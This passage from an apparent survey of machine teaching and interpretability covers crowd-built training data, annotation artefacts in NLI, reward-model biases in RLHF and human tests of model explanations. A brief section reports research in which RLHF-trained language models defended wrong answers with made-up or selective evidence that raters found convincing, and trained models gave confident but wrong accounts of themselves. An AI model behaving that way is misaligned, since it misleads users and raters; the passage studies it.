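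This explanation fits the people who started with both extremes and moved inward, but it doesn't explain those who worked along the scale. Khan and colleagues also devised it after seeing the results, and they didn't ask participants which properties they thought the robot was considering. If this explanation is right, people would start at the boundary when the objects differed in only one property, but Khan and colleagues left that test for later.

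### Teaching with a phone camera

The 100 Mechanical Turk workers in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* produced their own training examples. Each chose three similar objects at home, such as three jars of spice, and took 30 photographs of each with a phone. A program used these to retrain the last layer of Inception, an image-recognition network. The worker tested the resulting model on 15 new photographs, then trained a second model from scratch with 90 more. The researchers asked for a model that would recognise the objects "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and offered a bonus if the second model did better than the first.

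Two researchers went through the photographs and recorded what each worker had varied. The table gives the number of workers out of 100 for the first model.

| What the worker varied | In the training photographs | In the test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in the picture | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| None of these | 23 | 30 |

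Most workers understood that a model needs variety, but only 11 varied all four things in training. Of the 23 who varied nothing, five said afterwards that the photographs should be consistent. Another 47 varied the photographs of only some objects, which can mislead the model. If a worker photographs the cumin all over the kitchen but the curry only on the stove, the model can learn to treat the stove as evidence of curry. One worker suspected that a black stove behind the curry had confused the model because it looked like the cumin's black cap.

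Workers also had mistaken ideas about what the model could do. Nearly all of them sensibly showed the product's label, but many of those who mentioned labels assumed the model would read the words. Four workers photographed the contents, such as a heap of cinnamon powder, as well as the container. A person knows the powder and the jar belong together, but the model only receives two very different pictures under one name.

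The test photographs were less varied than the training photographs, and none of the workers who had trained on opened packages or their contents tested the model on them. A test on the same kitchen counter in the same light can't show whether the model relies on the counter. Twenty-two workers said they would change nothing the second time. On their own tests, their models had an average F-score of 0.98, where the maximum is 1 and both missed and mistaken identifications lower the score. Another 22 said they would add variety, and 13 of them added a kind they hadn't used before. Across all the workers, the only significant change was that fewer varied the background in the second training set. The average F-score was 0.75 both times.

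These scores are weak evidence of which way of teaching works best. Since everyone had different objects, the researchers couldn't run all the models on the same test, and a worker could get a high score by choosing dissimilar objects or easy test photographs. The evidence about how people test is stronger, because it comes directly from the photographs they took. Even with a bonus on offer, most people didn't look for the conditions in which their model would fail.

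### What teachers find out about the model

Simard and colleagues describe teaching as a loop in which such failures guide what the teacher does next. As long as the model can fit all the training examples, the teacher looks for a new item that the model gets wrong and adds it with the correct label. When the model can't fit them all, the teacher checks for wrong labels. If the labels are right, the model lacks a feature that would separate the items, and the teacher has to supply one.

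For example, suppose a web page belongs to a category if it mentions A or B but not both. A logistic regression classifier with one feature for A and one for B can't learn this, because it adds up weighted features. If A and B each raise a page's score, a page with both scores higher still. With a third feature for "mentions both", the classifier can give that feature a negative weight and get every case right. To fix the model, the teacher has to work out what it is missing, and so learns something about it.

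The loop depends on finding errors, which the phone users had trouble doing. Simard and colleagues recommend using ideas about the subject to search a large, varied collection. Someone building a classifier for recipes might search for "source of proteins" and discover recipes that use insects, which a random sample would probably miss. But they say that finding errors effectively is difficult and leave the problem outside the scope of their paper, which argues for the approach without testing it on users.

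An explanation of the model's answers could show the teacher where to look. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) tested explanations in active learning, where a program chooses which items a person should label, usually those the model is least certain about. The 36 participants, all from Mechanical Turk, read short profiles from census data and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the profile, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had contributed most to it. Each participant taught two models in random order, labelling 20 profiles for each. One model had started from two labelled examples, and the other had already received 200 correct labels.

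The explanations made no measurable difference to how well the models learned. In all three groups, the beginner model ended up between 64% and 67% accurate, and the advanced model stayed at about 80%. The explanations did affect how much people trusted the models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group with explanations rated its trust in the beginner model at 2.42 and in the advanced model at 2.99. In the other two groups, trust didn't follow the model's quality. So the explanations helped people tell a poor model from a better one, but people can do that without knowing what either model gets wrong.

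Workers who had done well on 20 practice profiles gave better labels with explanations than with predictions alone, but those who had done badly gave worse ones. The weaker workers more often agreed with the model when it was wrong, an effect called anchoring. The task made this worse because the program chose the hardest profiles. With the advanced model, workers in all three groups were right only 54% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance and left them poorly placed to reject a wrong explanation that looked confident.

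The group with explanations rated the mental effort at about 3 out of 5, compared with just over 2 for the group that saw only profiles. The increase was clear only among people who already knew something about AI, perhaps because they examined the charts more carefully. Satisfaction fell among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Each group had only 12 people, and these results depend on dividing the groups further, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as established effects. Of the effects, anchoring matters most for teaching, because a teacher who adopts the model's mistakes can't correct them.

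### Clues in crowd-written sentences

Even careful teachers can teach something other than what they intend. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction). To build a large collection called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind.

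Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should not be enough to tell whether they follow from their premises. The classifier was still right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

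The workers took shortcuts to write quickly, and these left clues that researchers call annotation artefacts. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise. For neutral sentences, they added a detail or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a clue to contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs.

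Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The guidelines that SNLI workers read included the example about the two dogs. Its entailed sentence contains "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words that predict entailment, and its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". The requesters were using the example to teach three logical relations, but workers seem to have learned a way of writing sentences for each one.

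The 67% result shows that the clues exist, but not that a model that sees both sentences uses them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its score on the hard items is far above chance, so it must have learned something about how the sentences relate. The gap of about 20 points suggests that it also relied heavily on the clues, although some hard items may be difficult for other reasons.

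As with the wolves in the snow, this can happen even when every label is correct. For example, "Nobody is outside" is correctly labeled as contradicting a premise about people in a park.

Models can also learn the habits of individual workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few workers wrote most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one worker wrote 24%. Adding a code for the worker who wrote each question raised a model's accuracy on that set from 52.2% to 56.4%. Another model could often identify the most productive workers from the text alone.

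Geva and colleagues then tested models on questions by people whose work was absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for five groups of occasional writers, compared with a random split of the same size. Those writers could have simply written harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran another test with the five most productive writers. The researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training set, keeping its size the same. If the questions were just hard, a few examples from the same writer should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. It hardly changed on MultiNLI, possibly because that dataset had about 400,000 examples and depended less on a few writers.

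More recent data also contains such clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI's crowd-written sentences scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on similar data that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's sentences apparently contained many of the same clues, in a more regular form. Hypothesis-only models do much worse on the data in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), but in its last two rounds a strong model given both sentences didn't do much better than they did. So a low hypothesis-only score doesn't guarantee that a model given the premise has learned to use it.

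### What reward models learn from raters

Developers of language models use crowds for another kind of lesson. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If W is the reward model, Q the question, and R₁ and R₂ the two answers, the usual formula is

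$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers R₁. It is 1/2 when the scores are equal and gets closer to 0 or 1 as the difference between them grows. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons. If raters prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many of their choices from length.

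Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this kind of substitution in five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They started with 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The data merges several collections, and Bharadwaj and colleagues treat all the choices in it as human.

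These percentages can't separate a preference for lists from a preference for something else in the answers that had lists. So Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature and keep the rest the same. The model then rewrote them again to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Reward models and commercial language models chose between the two versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

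The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so here the models had picked up a real preference. For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed with it 39.4% of the time. The features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

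So a slight lean toward jargon in the training data had become a firm preference in the models, one that people didn't share when nothing else differed between answers. Raters may have been rewarding the expertise that often accompanies jargon in ordinary answers. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but the commercial models chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

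The evidence on length also suggests that small preferences can grow. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined comparisons in which the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF turned a slight preference for length into a much stronger one. The formula helps explain how. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.008 points for each extra word. An answer with 50 extra words then gains 0.4 points, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers it. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, 500 extra words add 4 points, which corresponds to a 98% chance. Raters may never have compared answers that differ so much in length, but a language model in training can produce the longer ones and receive the higher scores.

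*Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a more troubling result, in which language models after RLHF defended wrong answers with made-up or selective evidence that people found more convincing. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed. The raters meant to reward good answers, but their ratings recorded which answers persuaded them.

### Telling a model what to ignore

If an explanation shows that a model relies on the wrong thing, the teacher could correct the explanation as well as the label. Workers in the income study tried to do this without being told how. Those who saw bar charts left 258 comments. Of these, 45% were too vague to use, but 81 asked to change how much a feature counted, and another 28 asked to remove, reverse or add a feature. One worker wrote "not sure why females would be rated negatively". Workers who saw only predictions mostly commented on people's jobs.

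According to *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Teso and Kersting had already proposed a way to use comments that a feature should be irrelevant. The program makes copies of the example in which only that feature differs, gives them the same label, and adds them to the training set. For the income model, it could copy a profile and change only the marital status. For the wolf classifier, it would need the same husky on grass, snow and sand, always labeled "husky". This is still teaching by example, except that the correction determines which examples to add. The copies are easy to make from a table of features but harder to make from photographs, because the program has to replace the snow without changing anything else.

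Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same idea to correct reward models. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of the five features, marked the answer with more of that feature as worse, and continued training the models on these pairs and the original data. The models had disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and this fell to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

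Such corrections can go too far or move the problem elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods for weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. The paper argues that a reward model usually relies on several such features, so removing one can shift the pressure to another. Gururangan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with SNLI. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral or entailed sentences, so it becomes a clue to those answers instead.

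A gentler option is to keep the suspicious examples but give them less weight. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does this for SNLI items that a model can answer confidently from the hypothesis alone. Leaving out this step lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.20 percentage points, but SNLI accuracy is a poor measure of the method. The test items contain the same clues, so a model that ignored them would have no particular reason to score higher.

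Another way is to put the teacher's correction directly into the loss. The teacher marks the parts of each input that shouldn't matter, and training penalizes the model if its score is sensitive to them:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \ell(x_n,y_n,\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2 + \mu \sum_n \sum_j A_{nj}\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_n)}{\partial x_{nj}}\right)^2$$

The first two terms are the ordinary training loss. In the third, f is the model's score for "wolf" before it becomes a probability, and A is 1 for the parts the teacher marked and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how quickly the score changes when part j of photograph n changes slightly. A large derivative suggests that the part matters, so the derivative also serves as a simple explanation of the model. The number μ sets the strength of the penalty.

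A small version of the wolf problem illustrates the effect. Let m be 1 for a wolf's muzzle and −1 for a husky's, and let s be 1 for snow and −1 for no snow. The score is

$$f = w_m m + w_s s$$

In all 20 training photographs, m and s are equal, so only the sum of the two weights affects the fit. If the sum has to be 2, the ordinary penalty on large parameters is smallest when both weights are 1. A husky in the snow has m = −1 and s = 1, so its score is 0 and the model gives it a 50% chance of being a wolf.

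Now the teacher marks snow as irrelevant. The derivative with respect to s equals w_s in every photograph, so the new term adds 20μw_s² to the loss. If 20μ is eight times λ, the best split is 1.8 for the muzzle and 0.2 for snow. The husky in the snow scores −1.6 and the chance of "wolf" falls to 17%, so the teacher has corrected the model without using any photographs of huskies in snow.

But someone has to notice the problem first, and that is hardest when the model's answers are right. In the income study, workers rated explanations of wrong predictions lower than explanations of right ones. Among the predictions they agreed with, however, their ratings didn't distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones. People teaching a model may not look closely at its reasons when they accept its answer.

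The penalty can also fail even when the teacher's diagnosis is correct. The teacher may mark the snowy ground but overlook the white light it reflects onto the animal's fur. The model can then detect snow from the fur, where the penalty doesn't apply.

A subtler failure is possible because a derivative describes only small changes. In the example with two weights, the effect of snow is the same everywhere, so a derivative of zero means that snow has no effect. A neural network, however, could add 2 to the score for "wolf" whenever snow covers more than half of the picture, and nothing otherwise. If snow covers 90% of every wolf photograph and none of the husky photographs, slightly changing the amount of snow doesn't change any photograph's score. All the derivatives are zero, so the penalty is zero, and an explanation based on those derivatives would suggest that the model ignores snow.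 Yet replacing all the snow in a wolf photograph with grass would lower its score by 2.

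## Testing whether a person understands a model

A teacher can tell a model to ignore snow only after finding out that the model uses it. Explanations are supposed to help people discover this, but people may feel well informed after reading one and still be wrong about the model. Researchers therefore ask people to predict what the model will do and compare the predictions with what it does.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that evaluation in the field mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They described two prediction tests that would give a score instead. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If a model labels any animal in snow a wolf, the right answer for a husky in snow is "wolf". In counterfactual simulation, people see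 both the input and the output, and say how to change the input to get a different output. For a wolf in snow, a good answer would be to replace the snow with grass.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, simplified the counterfactual test, and later studies mostly use their version. The experimenter alters the input, and the person only predicts the new output. This is much easier to run with many people, but it tests less of their understanding. Someone who would never have thought of removing the snow may still guess correctly after seeing the altered photograph.

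### What a prediction test assumes

These tests are based on the premises that a person who understands a model can predict its outputs on new inputs, and that people who haven't received the explanation can't already predict them equally well. If both are true, an explanation that conveys understanding must raise people's scores above those of a control group, so one that doesn't has conveyed no understanding.

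The test uses new inputs because people can memorise answers. A person who had memorised the wolf classifier's answers to 60 photographs would score 100% on them, but might not know that the classifier relies on snow. New photographs would reveal this, as long as they weren't near copies of the old ones. A high score on new photographs still wouldn't prove understanding, because the premise is only that understanding leads to good predictions. Someone who believed that the classifier relied on grey skies would also do well on winter photographs.

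The first premise fails for a person who knows the mechanism but can't carry out the calculation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), some participants could see all eight weights of a model that priced apartments by adding up weighted features. They guessed its outputs less accurately than any other group, including people who saw no weights. With a calculator they could have been right every time, but they had to do the multiplication in their heads.

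A prediction test measures the understanding people can use with the time and tools they have, so those conditions affect which explanations do well. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared faithful explanations, which reproduce the model accurately, with sparse ones, which mention only a few features. The sparse ones were best for forward simulation under time pressure, but the two kinds were equally good without it.

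The second premise fails if all the test items are easy. Suppose every test photograph shows either a wolf in the snow or a husky on grass. People who have read no explanation will name the animal and score close to 100%, so an explanation can barely improve their score. People who think the classifier relies on muzzles will also do as well as people who know it relies on snow. The test can distinguish these two groups only if it includes photographs of huskies in the snow or wolves on grass.

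### Predicting the answer instead of the model

Easy items are an extreme case of a more general problem. Suppose a model and a person both sort photographs into wolves and huskies, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The person knows nothing about the model and only says which animal she sees, yet she "predicts" the model's answer 82% of the time. The figure would be 80% if she and the model never made a mistake on the same photograph, and 100% if they made all the same mistakes.

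One remedy is to include many more items that the model gets wrong. If they make up half of the test, the same person agrees with the model on 90% of the items it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong, and so scores 50%. Someone who was right about the animals 60% or 100% of the time would get the same score. A balanced test also makes knowledge of the model easier to detect. If a person who always recognises the animal learns from an explanation to spot half of the model's mistakes, her score rises from 90% to 95% on ordinary photographs, but from 50% to 75% on the balanced set. However, a balanced score does not measure how often she would predict the model correctly in everyday use.

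Balancing doesn't help if people and the model make the same mistakes. If a husky looks so much like a wolf that it fools both, a person who knows nothing about the model will still predict its error. A study therefore also needs a baseline in which people see the same items without explanations. Only improvement over this baseline can count as evidence that the explanations help.

The explanation can also give away the answer. LIME, for instance, shows an estimate of the model's output and the important features, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation of a test item can read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that had people predict the model's output on the same items that the explanations described. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining some items and testing people on others. In the counterfactual test, people can keep the explanation in front of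 them, because it describes the original input and they have to predict the model's output on the altered one.

### Few explanations pass a controlled test

Hase and Bansal combined these three remedies and also required people to answer every question. If people can skip questions, an explanation that covers very few inputs can look excellent, because people answer only when it applies.

The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new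 inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. Half of the altered inputs kept their original output, so a participant who always repeated the original output would score 50%.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists important features with weights, and Anchor gives a rule that is almost always enough to produce the output. The prototype method uses a model that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, and shows the stored example most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the same 2,166 answers grouped first by data and then by test.

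| | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we should expect about one such result even if none of the explanations worked, so the evidence for these two is modest. Everyone was given explanations in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the examples twice. But the study was too small to show that the other explanations are useless, since most of the estimates could be off by 8 to 11 points in either direction.

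People scored well above 50% before they saw any explanations. They may have learned something from the 16 plain examples, or they may have misread the same reviews the model did. The baseline removes both effects from the comparison, but it doesn't show which one raised the scores.

One item shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its rating changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Anchor's rule was that a sentence like this one is positive if it contains "bittersweet". The rule doesn't cover sentences without that word, so it didn't help people with the altered version. LIME gave every word a very small weight, which suggested that changing the words would make little difference. Of the 13 answers people gave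 after seeing an explanation of some kind, 7 were right.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the system's answers better after explanations they rated highly. For the film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the census data was almost the same. On the census data, the composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. A weak connection between ratings and usefulness is still possible, since the ranges include small positive effects. But a researcher who collects only ratings can't assume that the highest-rated explanation helps people most.

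### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

People often want to predict a model's output so that they know when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether being better at predicting a model goes with being better at knowing when to overrule it, in four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. In the main experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and the workers either saw its weights or didn't. The simplest version showed that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. On ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same prices after rounding, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

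In the first experiment, with 1,250 workers, each person guessed the model's prediction of an apartment's price, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price. The group that saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model than the group that saw eight features and no weights, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions. They would have done better to follow the model, since it was more accurate than people on ordinary apartments.

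The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and took no account of the single bedroom, so its price was far too high. Workers who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than workers who didn't, even though one might expect the weights to help them notice the error. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

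The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which workers estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the earlier difference. The weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People may also have kept their own estimates close to the number they had just guessed for the model. Those who could see the weights guessed a high number because they understood the model. The others guessed too low because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this would have made their own estimates of the apartment's price more accurate.

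The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, so people had no earlier guess to stay close to. Those who saw the weights still corrected the model less. When a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, everyone's estimates improved and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This supports the idea that the weights took up people's attention. It also suggests an easy fix, although a designer can add such a message only if something other than the user can recognise an unusual case.

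In a pilot study, workers who saw the weights of the two-feature model gave initial estimates closer to its predictions, even for apartments whose predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had apparently learned the model's rule and begun using it. Such workers would do well on a prediction test, but because they price apartments the way the model does, they would have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

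All four experiments used linear models of apartment prices and people without special training, so an estate agent might have reacted differently to an apartment with three bathrooms. Even so, the results show that people who do well at forward simulation can't necessarily supervise a model.

### Finding the intruder

People can also take prediction tests on parts of a model. An early example concerns topic models, which treat each document in a large collection as a mixture of "topics". Each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. Researchers usually listed the most probable words of a few topics and expected readers to agree that they made sense. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to find the intruder among six words. Five were the most probable words of a topic, and the intruder was improbable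 in that topic but probable in another. "Apple" is easy to find among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the topic has no clear theme, people have to guess, and about one guess in six will be right.

Doshi-Velez and Kim count this test as a form of forward simulation, because people have to tell the model's real output from a corrupted one. Unlike in the tests above, nobody tries to teach the workers anything. The test measures how well a topic matches words that people already group together. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was part of the model's topic.

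Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper articles and to Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. They also measured each model's statistical fit, which is how much probability it gave to the words of documents it wasn't trained on. The correlated topic model usually had the best fit, but people found its intruders least often. Across all the models, those with better fit tended to score lower on the intruder test.

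Part of this trend may come from the test. The correlated topic model allows topics to be related, so an intruder taken from a related topic may fit in fairly well even when both topics are clear. The trend also rests on only nine fitted models for each collection. But the results are enough to show that statistical fit can't replace asking people.

A second test checked whether people agreed with the topics a model assigned to a document. Workers read the title and the first few sentences, then tried to pick the one topic out of four that didn't belong. They agreed with the model about the article "Lindy Hop", which is about a dance, but much less about "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

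### Which image activates the unit?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether examples teach people what a unit in an image network responds to. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images, made by repeatedly adjusting an image to increase the unit's activation. Many researchers had used synthetic images to work out what units detect, and the study included photographs only as a simple comparison.

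People did better with photographs than with synthetic images. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% without any reference images. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 91% versus 72%. With a single strongly activating image, the scores fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images, so people learned more from several examples and from seeing images that did not activate the unit. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't, which supports using crowd workers for such tests.

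The 92% is harder to interpret, because both the reference images and the test photographs came from the extremes. Suppose the nine reference photographs all show wolves in the snow, and the test offers a choice between another wolf in the snow and a teapot. Anyone will choose the wolf, whether they think the unit detects wolves, snow or grey fur. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs on purpose, to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. They also report that participants often surprised them by finding the right image, and that they couldn't tell how the participants had done it. Some participants may have matched pictures by general resemblance without forming any idea of what the unit detects.

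Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same test on Mechanical Turk to compare nine image networks. Scale could plausibly make networks easier to interpret, since a larger network has more units and might not need to store several concepts in each, and networks trained on more images make decisions that are more like people's. The smallest network was GoogLeNet, which the earlier experiments had used, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

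People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network when given photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs for all nine networks. Scores fell dramatically when the test photographs were less extreme, so the 80% applies only to the easiest version of the task. The study found no evidence that units become clearer as networks grow, but it tested only single units, and larger networks might still be easier to understand in some other way.

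Testing each unit with 30 people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, have since proposed an automatic measure that agrees well with the human scores.

### When a language model explains itself

Language models can explain their own answers in words, often in ways that sound reasonable. Counterfactual simulation can check whether people learn anything about the model from these explanations. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim, so the user will expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says that they don't, the explanation has given the user a false picture of the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

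*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores explanations by their simulation precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the output people infer from the explanation matches the model's actual output. The score leaves out questions that the explanation doesn't settle, but people disagree about which ones those are. For example, when an explanation compared the lifespans of two other animals, some annotators thought it also settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed how the model approached such questions. Others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Annotators were therefore instructed to judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer.

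Longer outputs are harder to test. Given a model's explanation that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not the wording. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), explanations in the 2025 work on such tasks helped more when a task depended on skill than when it depended on knowledge.

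Simulation precision has no baseline, so a high score doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by having the predictor answer once without the explanation and once with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the same approach with people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from a "robot" (actually GPT-4), and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up and gave their reasons, first without its explanation and then with it. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Some follow-ups made small changes that could reverse the answer, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?"

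The explanations improved people's predictions. They may have shown people how GPT-4 reasons, or they may have taught people a fact they needed for the follow-up question. Someone who learns the fact can work out the correct answer, which will often match GPT-4's answer because GPT-4 is often correct. Comparing predictions with and without explanations can't separate these two effects. Another group could receive the same facts without being told that they came from the model. Any difference between this group and the group that saw the explanations would then be due to what people had learned about the model.

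Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less mostly because it already predicted better without explanations. On one type of follow-up, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, which is worse than chance. It could decline to guess for lack of information, and declining probably counted as an error. Some of its improvement may therefore come from declining less often. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by requiring an answer to every question.

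Studies with people are slow and expensive, so much recent work uses only language models as predictors, and its results don't always agree with Hong and Roth's. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two models with five predictors of different strengths. Before the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations didn't help any of the predictors. After training, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models described confidently and in detail what would change their answers, but they were often wrong.

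## Teaching people what a model has learned

In a lesson about what a wolf classifier has learned, the right label for each photograph is the one the classifier gives it, so a husky in the snow that it mistakes for a wolf is labeled "wolf". The lesson has to include some of these mistakes, because all the other photographs would have the same label in an ordinary lesson about dogs and wolves.

A lesson about the truth should concentrate on the cases that people get wrong, which may be quite different from the cases that teach them what a model has learned. The same examples therefore rarely serve both purposes, although similar procedures can be used to choose them. The procedure is easiest to follow when the goal is to teach the truth, as it is for a requester who wants accurate labels.

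### A worker who switches between rules

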